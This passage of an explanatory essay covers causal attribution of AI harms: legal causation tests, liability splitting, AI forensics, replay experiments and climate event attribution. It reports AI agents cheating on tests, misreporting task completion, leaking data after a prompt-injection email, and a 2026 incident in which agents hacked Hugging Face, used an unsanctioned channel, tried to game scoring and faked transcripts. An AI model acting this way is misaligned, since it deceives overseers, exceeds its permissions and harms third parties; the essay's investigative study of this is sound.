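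More data of the same kind cannot settle the matter either. In another of their examples, 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of a nuclear weapons test, when 18 cases would have been expected. The radiation may have caused mutations in six people and had no effect on the rest, in which case it contributed to a quarter of the cases. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, in which case it contributed to all 24. Both explanations give the same totals, so investigators could distinguish them only with knowledge of the biology.

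After an overdose, a doctor may be able to say whether the patient's kidneys would have failed by the autumn anyway. When somebody blames an AI system for a breakdown or a lost job, it will often be much harder to say whether the event would have happened anyway. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the healthy time that people lost, at least on average, so that a harm that came a day early counts for less than one that came ten years early.

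### When either of two causes was enough

The but-for test behind these calculations fails in cases like that of the two campfires, which lawyers and philosophers call overdetermination.

Suppose an employer screens job applications with two AI models from different suppliers, and rejects anyone either model marks as unsuitable. Both models wrongly mark the same applicant. The employer would still have rejected her if only one of them had done so. Under the but-for test, then, neither mark caused the rejection, and each supplier avoids liability because the other's model also made a mistake.

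In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix that built on earlier work by Hart, Honoré and Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Under his NESS test, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. The set must contain only conditions that actually existed, but it doesn't have to contain all of them.

The first model's mark and the employer's rule that one mark is enough together guarantee a rejection, so they form a sufficient set. Without the mark, the rule alone would not lead to a rejection, so the mark is a necessary element of that set and therefore a cause. The second model's mark also existed, but the set need not include it. By the same reasoning, the second mark is a cause, and so is the employer's rule, since it is a necessary element of both sets.

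*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) shows how to write this as an equation. Here it would be *rejected = first mark or second mark*, which combines two causal laws, one for each model. Wright is sceptical of formal models, but Beckers argues that they can express his test. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it. Wright is not neutral about his own test, but it is difficult to see how anyone could defend holding neither supplier responsible.

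Unlike merging fires, overlapping failures to act are common. Suppose the pharmacy's page has no warning about kidney disease, and the patient would not have read one. Adding the warning alone would have changed nothing, and neither would reading the page as it was. Each side can truthfully say that its own omission made no difference. Lawyers find these cases harder than the fire cases, partly because they look so ordinary that people miss the overdetermination.

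### When one cause gets there first

Greenland and Robins give the example of a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, even if he would have died anyway. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the harm before a second can. In overdetermination, both causes operate. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that the exact meaning of both terms tends to remain elusive, but the practical difference is fairly clear.

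Beckers and colleagues describe an AI version. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp it cannot identify. One of two neighbouring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees. Had it done nothing, the rebels would have killed them, so the bombing fails the but-for test.

Beckers and colleagues can still count the bombing as a cause, because their definition, which they take from a theory of "actual causation" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, allows them to hold other facts at their actual values. Two equations describe the case:

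- refugees die = the bomb kills them, or the rebels kill them
- the rebels kill them = the rebels attack, and the bomb has not already killed the refugees

If we remove the bombing and let the model's equations determine everything else, the rebels kill the refugees. But in reality the rebels killed nobody, and if we hold that fact fixed when we remove the bombing, the refugees survive. The bombing is therefore an actual cause of their deaths. The rebels' plan is not a cause, because removing only the plan doesn't save the refugees, whichever facts we hold fixed.

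The theory treats the job applicant slightly differently from the NESS test. Removing one model's mark would not save her application, whichever facts are held fixed, so the theory counts the two marks together as the cause and each mark as only part of it. A supplier's lawyer might try to use that distinction in the supplier's defence.

The result depends on which equations the analyst chooses. If they leave out who killed the refugees and say only that the refugees die if the drone bombs or the rebels attack, the case has the same form as the job application. The drone and the rebels are then equal parts of one cause, although the rebels never fired a shot. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such choices, but reply that they cannot do so properly until somebody has written down the causal structure. An expert who has to publish the equations at least gives the other side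 specific assumptions to challenge.

### When a caused injury counts as harm

An AI system can cause an injury while preventing a worse one. In Beckers and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The manufacturer allows a driver ten seconds to take over, but a collision with that car is eight seconds away. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and he is injured.

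| What the car could do | Result for Bob | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence (what it did) | Injured | 0.5 |
| Nothing | Hits the stationary car, injured much more severely | 0 |
| Alert Bob, if he drives as well as he claims | Unhurt | 1 |

Under the formal definition, the car harmed Bob if he is worse off than the default and if its action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the first condition holds, since 0.5 is less than 1. The second condition depends on comparing steering into the fence with doing nothing. The car never actually hit the stationary one. If we hold that fixed and remove the steering, Bob is unhurt, so the second condition also holds and the car harmed him.

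That conclusion sounds unfair, since the car may have saved Bob's life, but it follows from the same step that identified the drone as a cause. Beckers and colleagues therefore define "strict harm", which adds a third condition that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, must not have led to something even worse. Doing nothing would have led to the severe crash, so comparing the car's action with doing nothing doesn't show strict harm. The manufacturer can say that its car harmed Bob and that the harm was justified.

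Bob replies that there was a third option: if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and nobody would have been hurt. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't decide between the two positions. But the manufacturer wrote the ten-second rule that removed the third option, and it seems wrong to let a company remove an alternative by design and then cite its absence as a defence. Experts can separately test whether Bob could have avoided the crash in eight seconds.

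The default also stops the definition from treating every missed benefit as harm. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one and depends on it, but does not harm a waiter in a country where people don't tip. Someone who complains that a free chatbot failed to spot a disease would first have to show that users were entitled to expect it to do so.

### Dividing liability among suppliers

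When a harm has several causes, the probabilities of causation don't determine how much each party should pay. Greenland and Robins point out that for people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, the fractions of lung cancer attributable to each add up to more than one, because some of the cancers needed both. If the asbestos and tobacco companies each paid their own fraction, a patient could receive more than the whole loss. Greenland and Robins regard the split between parties as a legal question that scientific evidence can't settle.

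Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi's *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* proposes a liability formula that a manufacturer and its suppliers could write into their contracts before any failure occurs. Every component has a specification, which states what it should output for a given input. Repairing a component means replacing it with one that meets its specification. After a failure, the method finds the smallest sets of components whose repair would have prevented it. A component's liability depends on how serious the failure would still be if every other component in such a set were repaired and that one were not.

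One example is an emergency braking system that must not brake with a force above 250. The speedometer and the radar signal are each too high by 10, a braking coefficient is too high by 8, and the final control step adds another 10. The system brakes with a force of 420.

| Repaired | Braking force | Amount above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 420 | 170 |
| Speedometer only | 380 | 130 |
| Radar only | 380 | 130 |
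| Coefficient only | 420 | 170 |
| Final control step only | 410 | 160 |
| Any two of the first three | 220 at most | 0 |

Repairing any two of the first three faults prevents the failure, but repairing only one does not, so no single fault passes the but-for test. The amount above the limit is 130 when only the radar is repaired and 170 when only the coefficient is repaired. The speedometer's share before scaling is the average of these, 150. The same calculation gives 150 for the radar and 130 for the coefficient. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shares are about 35% for the speedometer, 35% for the radar and 30% for the coefficient.

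The supplier of the final control step pays nothing, although its part was defective, because none of the smallest sets includes that part. This is defensible as a finding about cause, but a manufacturer that wants to discourage careless work would need a separate contract clause.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is the usual way to split a joint result fairly. It averages each participant's contribution over every possible combination of participants. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, so Aryan and colleagues limit the size of the sets they examine. They compared their method with the Shapley value on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 components. With sets of up to three components, the results differed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 2, in at most 7.3% of cases. The comparison used simple artificial systems whose inputs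 nobody contested.

In a dispute over a chatbot, the parties would probably fail to agree even on the specification. An engineer can state what a speedometer should read at a given speed, but nobody has written down the correct answer to every question that a patient might ask. The pharmacy and the model's developer would each say that the question about kidney disease was the other's job. The method also doesn't cover flaws in the manufacturer's own design, which Aryan and colleagues leave for future work. For example, every part of Bob's car might have met its specification, with the ten-second rule as the only flaw.

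## Reconstructing what the AI system did

An investigator has to establish what each component received and produced before anyone can divide liability between them. For the pharmacy's chatbot, that means finding the woman's question, the instructions the pharmacy gave the model, any documents the software added to the question, and the version of the model that answered. Some of this information may be lost before she leaves hospital.

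### Preserving the evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. Investigators of computer crime already collect the shortest-lived evidence first, copying a machine's memory before its disk. In an AI system, the calculations in progress on the chip disappear first, because the next request may overwrite them. Next is the context window, the complete text that the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents. Unless the operator logs it, it usually disappears when the request ends. Logs and document stores last longer, although a store changes whenever somebody edits a document. The model's weights and training data last longest.

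Investigators should first collect the accessible evidence that will disappear soonest, even if more durable evidence would prove more. They often can't get the durable evidence anyway. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the developer usually holds the material that best explains an incident, while the people harmed may have only the conversation.

Even the record of the conversation may be deleted before anyone asks for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some business customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A patient who sees a lawyer six weeks after her overdose could therefore be too late to obtain the conversation, so the lawyer's first letter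 should ask the pharmacy and the developer to stop deleting records. The paper recommends that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when someone needs to investigate, and keep logs longer where harm is more likely or more severe.

Investigators also have to show that nobody has altered the evidence since they collected it. For a fixed file, they can record a hash (a short code that changes if the file does) and note everyone who handles the file. This is harder for a document store that changes every day, because a copy made in March doesn't show what the store contained in February.

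### Identifying the system

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to go beyond the model's name and give the exact version of the model and the system around it, settings such as the degree of randomness, and the tools the system could use. They also want developers to keep the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

Changing the system prompt can alter an AI system's behaviour even when the model stays the same. In May 2025, a modification to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who tested the same model without that prompt would probably have found nothing wrong.

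Even a developer who knows which version was running can't always identify the cause. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively. OpenAI had every record of what it had changed, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together.

Outsiders usually have to take a company's word for which version was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", meaning a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model, settings and documents that produced it. Without that link, a regulator who tests the chatbot today has to assume it has not changed since it answered the patient.

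### What each level of access allows

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access and illustrate them with an invented case that three parties investigate. In it, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Finding in the invented case | Confidence |
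|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer (full access, or "white box") | Weights, training data, deployment records | Links the behaviour to corrupted training examples | High |
| The firm (partial access, or "grey box") | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, records of tool use | A suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator (outside access only, or "black box") | Outputs, timing, the version name it is given | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but could come from the model or its input | Low |

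Real access is often patchier than this. An investigator might have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

The confidence ratings come from an invented case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a collection of real investigations. The ratings also don't account for the investigator's interests. In the invented case, the developer finds that its own training data was corrupted and reports it, but a real developer might prefer to blame a document that the firm had supplied. Methods for tracing an output to training data are often approximate, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat their results as indicators rather than proof. The methods are also often hard for outsiders to reproduce, so a court could end up with a "high confidence" finding that only the defendant can check.

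### Rebuilding the sequence of events

An exchange with a simple chatbot may be just a question and an answer, but an AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, may take thousands of steps. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the timestamped inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other software around the model. An investigator can then see from the log, for example, that the model wrote a correct warning and the pharmacy's website cut it off.

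An agent's own statement that it finished a task is weak evidence that it did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check showed that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them. An investigator should therefore compare the agent's log with records that someone else kept, such as a bank's list of payments.

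Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this can be revealing. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent wrote that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A written intention to break a rule is therefore good evidence against an agent, while innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence in its favour.

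### Listing the rival explanations

Once the sequence of events is clear, investigators have to explain it. Drawing on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how people built and configured the system. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the system received. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the system noticed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use this last term for observable behaviour, without assuming that an AI system thinks like a person.

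Applied to the medicine case, the groups suggest different records to look for.

| Kind of factor | Possible explanation | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The pharmacy never instructed the chatbot to ask about kidney disease | System prompt, log of changes |
| Contextual | The software added an outdated leaflet to the question | Full text the model received, copy of the document store |
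| Cognitive | The model received a kidney warning and overlooked it | The same text, the answer and any written reasoning |

More than one row can apply. An outdated leaflet may explain why the model got the dose wrong, and a missing instruction may explain why it did not ask a question that would have exposed the mistake.

Public information often isn't enough to choose between explanations. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could name plausible contributing factors, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for a user's request or had recognized that they weren't and followed them anyway. These possibilities might need different fixes.

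Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several kinds of attack, including corrupted training data and malicious instructions hidden in documents. They also insist on including the possibility that there was no attack and a model working as designed produced a harmful output. This possibility is easy to neglect because blaming an unknown attacker suits both the developer and the company using the model. Investigators should also consider whether a user manipulated the chatbot into giving the dangerous answer or edited a screenshot of its answer.

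The fault may also lie outside the model. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and found that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. The review covers coding agents, but the pharmacy's chatbot also depends on a document search, a set of instructions and a web page, any of which could have failed.

### Replay as an experiment

Rival explanations are useful if they predict different results when somebody changes one thing and reruns the system. If the leaflet caused the dangerous answer, removing the leaflet should make that answer rare.

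Suppose investigators have the pharmacy's original model and settings. They run the woman's question 500 times with the leaflet and 500 times without it, and keep everything else the same.

| Input | Runs | Runs that answer "3 grams a day" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the leaflet | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Without the leaflet | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

risk ratio = 12% ÷ 0.6% = 20

excess fraction = (20 − 1) ÷ 20 = 95%

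The investigators decided which runs included the leaflet, so nothing about the patients can confound the comparison. If the replay matches the original conditions, the best estimate is a probability of at least 95% that the chatbot would not have given this answer without the leaflet. The 95% is a minimum because the leaflet might also have prevented the answer in some runs. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three cases. The usual 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 6 to 63, which puts the excess fraction between 84% and 98%. Investigators can narrow that range by running the chatbot more times, which is much easier than finding more patients.

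This explains why the words appeared on the screen, but it doesn't show that the woman believed them, that she took 3 grams, or that the dose rather than her infection put her in hospital. Suppose doctors put the chance that the dose was responsible at 52%. If this is independent of whether the leaflet caused the chatbot's answer, the chance that the leaflet led to her hospital stay could be as low as 0.95 × 0.52, or 49%. The chatbot's answer would then be slightly more likely than not to have caused the stay, while the leaflet might not be.

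Another cause can have an excess fraction as high as the leaflet's 95%. The leaflet's publisher could ask for another 500 runs that keep the leaflet but add an instruction telling the system to ask about kidney disease before giving a dose. If only 3 of those runs produced the dangerous answer, the missing instruction would also have an excess fraction of 95%. As with asbestos and tobacco, both results would be correct, because the answer usually needed both causes. Each party has an interest in paying for the replay that removes the other party's mistake, so it would be sensible for them to agree on the list of changes before anyone runs a replay.

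Auditors use the same design to test hiring software. They change one attribute of a job application, such as the applicant's name or age, and run the system again. A consistent difference in the scores shows that the attribute affects the output. It doesn't show that a particular applicant lost the job because of that attribute, since a recruiter might have rejected her anyway. The test can also miss discrimination that works through details the auditors left unchanged, such as a postcode.

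### Random variation, retired models and changed surroundings

Even with the leaflet, 440 of the 500 runs did not produce the dangerous answer. If the pharmacy's lawyer typed in the question ten times, he or she would have a 28% chance of never seeing it. The lawyer would need 24 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that says it "could not reproduce" an answer should therefore say how many times it tried.

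According to *AUDITA*, systems with fixed weights, fixed tools and controlled randomness can repeat a run exactly. Even then, the paper's replays had to run one at a time, because processing several together changes how the computer rounds numbers. When another company hosts the model, the paper can only estimate how much a change affects the risk, so it also reports how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

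If the developer has retired the model, investigators may have to test its successor. Correct answers from the successor prove little about the original. If the successor gives the dangerous answer, the allegation becomes more plausible, but investigators have still tested a different model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure programmes that let investigators of serious incidents use the original version in its original environment.

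The AI system's environment also changes. A shopping agent that runs again a month later will find different prices and products. Investigators can instead give it the web pages it saw the first time, if someone saved them. But if they remove the suspect input and the agent then opens a page it didn't originally visit, they will have no recording of that page and will have to guess what it would have contained. The other side can reasonably challenge that guess.

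### When two commands look the same

A log may accurately record every command without showing whether each one had any effect. *AUDITA* introduces a test called CulpaBench, which contains more than 1,000 simulated accidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. In one kind of accident, two commands both take effect, and either would have been enough to cause the harm. In another, the record contains the same two commands, but a lock stops one of them, called the "inert twin", before it reaches the machinery.

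The transcripts of the two accidents are identical, so a method that reads only transcripts must give the same verdict on both and be wrong about one of them. The language models acting as judges named a single culprit each time. They made almost no errors when one command had no effect, but did badly when both commands were causes. A more intelligent judge would have the same problem, because the information it needs is not in the transcript.

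*AUDITA* adds that information by having the sender sign each command and state what change it should bring about. The system first discards any command whose intended change did not occur or did not contribute to the accident. It then replays the events without the remaining commands to determine what would have happened otherwise.

Transcripts are also weak evidence of failures to act. In 74 of the simulated accidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued the required order to halt. When the researchers did not explicitly list the silent party as a candidate, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs. *AUDITA* treats a missing order as a possible cause if somebody had a registered duty to give it.

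*AUDITA* made no errors on the main CulpaBench accidents, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy. The same researchers designed the method and the test, the simulated facility had no randomness, and they worked out the correct answers by replaying events with changes, as the method does. They also tested it on teams of language models solving school maths problems. Its error there was 0.159 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for the Shapley value. The Shapley value did better with the weakest model they tried.

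The guarantees also require that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel and that nobody steals the keys used to sign commands. Later in 2026, investigators published an account of agents that had communicated outside approved channels and tampered with their own records.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. After using an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face could describe much of what the intruder had done, but did not know which model the system ran on. The company said it might have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or a freely available model without restrictions.

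Neither was right. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. Hugging Face had left out the possibility that no human attacker was involved.

The two companies made the connection by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate unusual activity in its own network, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

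The matching credentials were evidence of a possible connection, and the other two matches made it more likely. A server's name alone would have been weak evidence, since an intruder could have been misusing OpenAI's server. OpenAI's announcement is particularly credible because it went against the company's own interests.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face recovered from the agent's logs and compared with its own logs. The number of actions does not measure the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that every destructive command the agent sent to cloud services included a setting that only simulates the result. Someone who read the commands but missed that setting would have greatly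 overestimated the harm.

Investigators with access to OpenAI's records reached a different view of the agents' motives. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The terms of their access let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

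Hugging Face had inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the answers to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scoring system, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, so Hugging Face's inference was at least partly right.

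Some of the transcripts were false because agents had found ways to make them show one command while a different one ran. In one harmless trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI wasn't using one that did.

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7%, contained a faked command or output. That is a share of transcripts, not of recorded actions. It also can't be applied to all of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, because nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board. Every fake they found was a small, obvious trial. The true share is probably higher, because their automated search missed some cases they knew about and a skilful fake would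 be harder to find.

To partly check the transcripts against the message board, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Their first collection was much narrower, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out its limits, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board, and they revised their findings substantially.

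Wijk and colleagues could not replay the events with the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That precaution was reasonable, but it prevented an important experiment. They thought impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, and the natural test would be to run the same model, safely contained, on similar tasks it could solve.

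The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident they would have noticed it. A party that disliked their findings could fairly ask for a second analysis with an unrelated model.

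The evidence showed that OpenAI's agents were the source, but whether the company should have stopped them sooner is a separate question of fault. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

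## How climate science attributes a single event

The replay problem is harder for climate scientists, because nobody can rerun last summer's weather without human greenhouse gas emissions. Oil companies and campaigners also argue over their findings. For a long time, climate scientists declined to attribute any single event to climate change.

### From refusal to a fraction of the risk

Climate scientists once declined to attribute a single heatwave to climate change because almost any heatwave could also have happened by chance in a cooler climate. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, still said that individual extreme events "cannot be attributed to external influences", although a change in their probability might be.

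The physicist Myles Allen had already proposed a solution to this problem in *Liability for climate change* (2003), which began by asking whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. He proposed simulating the climate twice, once as it is and once without human emissions, and comparing how often the event occurs in each.

Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) then applied this approach to a real disaster in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*. They called whether human influence had caused the heatwave, in a simple deterministic sense, "an ill-posed question", and asked how much human influence had raised the risk. They set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average for summer temperature across much of Europe, which only 2003 had exceeded since the records began in 1851. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled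 the risk of a summer above that threshold.

The best estimate was a fourfold increase in risk, which gives a fraction of attributable risk of 75%. This is the climate scientists' name for the excess fraction. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of 2 to 10 times for the increase, or 50% to 90% for the fraction.

In a companion article, Allen and a senior British lawyer argued that the human share of the risk was approaching a level that might matter to a court, according to Grist's *Study says human activity raises risk of heat waves; lawsuits possible*. This tied the method to lawsuits almost from the start and gave the likely defendants a reason to distrust it.

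### The protocol

World Weather Attribution, an academic collaboration that began in 2014, routinely applies Allen's idea and often publishes within weeks of an event. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's eight-step method.

The first step is choosing an event. The group should choose by the severity of the impact, regardless of the result it expects, and must record why it did or didn't analyse an event. Some bias remains, because events that warming makes rarer give the group fewer cases to study.

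Next, the group defines the event by a measurement, an area, a duration and a season, such as the highest three-day rainfall along a stretch of coast. It then studies all events at least that extreme. Averaging over a large area reduces random noise, which tends to increase the probability ratio (climate scientists' name for the risk ratio), so a researcher who wanted a dramatic result could choose a larger area. Under the protocol, the definition should reflect either the damage or the rarity of the weather, and the group should put its reasons in writing.

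The event that a study attributes is always the weather, even when deaths prompted the study. Philip and colleagues argue that the link between heat and deaths changes too quickly to treat as constant. After the 2003 heatwave, Paris and Barcelona introduced heat plans, and deaths from high temperatures there more than halved.

In the third step, the group fits a statistical curve to past observations and lets the curve shift with the global temperature, then uses it to estimate the probability of the event today and in about 1900. The group leaves out the event that prompted the study, because including it would exaggerate the trend. It also checks the data for errors, such as the misplaced decimal points that had produced a day with 660 mm of rain at one weather station.

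A trend in the records could have another cause, such as irrigation or air pollution, so the group also needs climate models. It tests each one before using it:

- Is the model detailed enough? A model with a 200 km grid cannot represent a tropical cyclone.
- Do its extremes vary as much as the real ones?
- Does it produce them for the right physical reasons? Philip and colleagues admit that they have only partial ways of checking this.

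Many models fail. For heatwaves in India, the group rejected a whole generation of models because they simulated strong warming on the hottest afternoons, but the records showed none. If fewer than two models pass, the group does not consider the result robust.

The fifth step is Allen's comparison. The remaining models simulate today's climate and one without human emissions, or the climate from the 19th century to now. Since models can be too hot or too wet, the group compares events of equal rarity. In a study of floods in Bangladesh, the real rainfall was 14.2 mm a day over ten days, an amount expected about once in 11 years. One model's once-in-11-years rainfall was 16.9 mm a day, so the group used that as the model's threshold.

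The group then combines the estimates from observations and models in a weighted average. If the estimates differ by more than their margins of error can explain, the group widens the final range. If observations and models contradict each other outright, it doesn't combine them.

The last two steps are to discuss separately who was vulnerable and to publish the results. Vulnerability can be the main finding. When São Paulo ran short of water, the group found no trend towards lower rainfall, but many more people were using the water and each was using more.

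### A heatwave in April 2026

World Weather Attribution's *Climate change exposes hundreds of millions to longer and deadlier pre-monsoon heat* (2026) applies the protocol to north-western India and Pakistan. The event was the hottest 15-day period in April, measured by daily maximum temperature. In today's climate, a period that hot occurs about once every five Aprils.

The group estimated that warming had made the event about 2, 15 or 102 times more likely, depending on which of three sets of temperature records it used. Nineteen climate models passed the tests. As a check, the group repeated the analysis for the hottest 15 days in April and May together.

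| | April only | April and May |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio from observations | 15.1 (0.11 to 186,000) | 1.29 (0.65 to 2.73) |
| Probability ratio from models | 2.31 (0.19 to 48.3) | 1.76 (0.52 to 7.31) |
| Combined | 2.94 (0.16 to 242) | 1.39 (0.60 to 3.57) |
| Fraction of attributable risk, from the combined figure | 66% | 28% |

World Weather Attribution's headline result was that climate change had roughly tripled the probability of the heatwave. It also called the heatwave "significantly more likely", but the range for that factor runs from 0.16 to 242, which includes 1, or no change. The claim that warming makes such heat more likely is still well founded, because many earlier studies and basic physics support it, but an opponent could rightly point out that these figures alone don't establish it.

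Adding one month to the event's definition lowers the fraction of attributable risk from 66% to 28%, below the 50% threshold that matters to many courts. The group published both figures, and neither is wrong. Heat like this is unusual in April and common in May, and the group gives reasons for caring about early heat. A defendant's expert would choose the second definition and could give reasons too.

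### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010, temperatures in western Russia were more than 5°C above average. About 55,000 people died. Two groups of scientists then published findings that seemed to contradict each other.

Dole, Hoerling and colleagues concluded in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* (2011) that the heatwave was mainly natural. A stationary high-pressure system had trapped hot air over the region, as in many earlier heatwaves there, and July temperatures there had shown no significant warming between 1880 and 2009. Rahmstorf and Coumou, also in 2011, estimated an 80% probability that the heat record would not have occurred without the warming since 1980, and stated that this contradicted Dole and colleagues.

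Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, showed that both conclusions could be right. They ran a climate model more than a thousand times for each of two decades. A heatwave as hot as that of 2010 came once in 99 years in the simulated 1960s and once in 33 years in the simulated 2000s. The risk had tripled, so two thirds of it was attributable to the warming between those decades. But a once-in-33-years heatwave had become only about 1°C hotter, a small part of the 5°C by which the 2010 heatwave exceeded normal temperatures. Natural variability therefore explained most of the heat, even though warming accounted for most of the risk of reaching that temperature.

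Otto and colleagues described their numbers as illustrative, because their model ran 3°C too hot and the result depended on how they corrected it. They also compared two decades without working out how much of the warming between them was due to people. The reconciliation leaves a real disagreement about evidence unsettled. Dole and colleagues looked for a trend from 1880, whereas Otto and colleagues started in 1950, partly because some weather stations had moved from city centres to airports before then.

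Someone who wants to minimise a cause can therefore ask how much it added to the size of the event, while someone who wants to emphasise it can ask how much it raised the probability of crossing a threshold. The same could happen in a dispute over a chatbot that slightly worsened someone's severe depression. The chatbot might account for little of the person's distress but most of the risk that they would need hospital treatment that month.

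Hannart, Pearl and colleagues proposed in *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events* (2016) that climate scientists state which kind of causation they mean. On the usual assumptions, the figures for Russia give a probability of necessity of 67% and a probability of sufficiency of 2%. Warming was probably necessary for the heatwave, but was far from sufficient to cause one in any particular July.

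With a milder threshold, the probability of sufficiency can exceed the probability of necessity. If warming raises the chance of a merely warm July from 50% to 90%, the probability of necessity is 44% and the probability of sufficiency is 80%. Hannart and colleagues regard necessity as the relevant quantity for compensation after an event and sufficiency as more useful for planning.

### Storylines

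Some climate scientists object to the focus on probability. Under their "storyline" approach, researchers take the weather pattern as given and ask how warming changed its effects. For the Russian heat wave, they would start with the high-pressure system and work out how much hotter the air beneath it was because of greenhouse gases.

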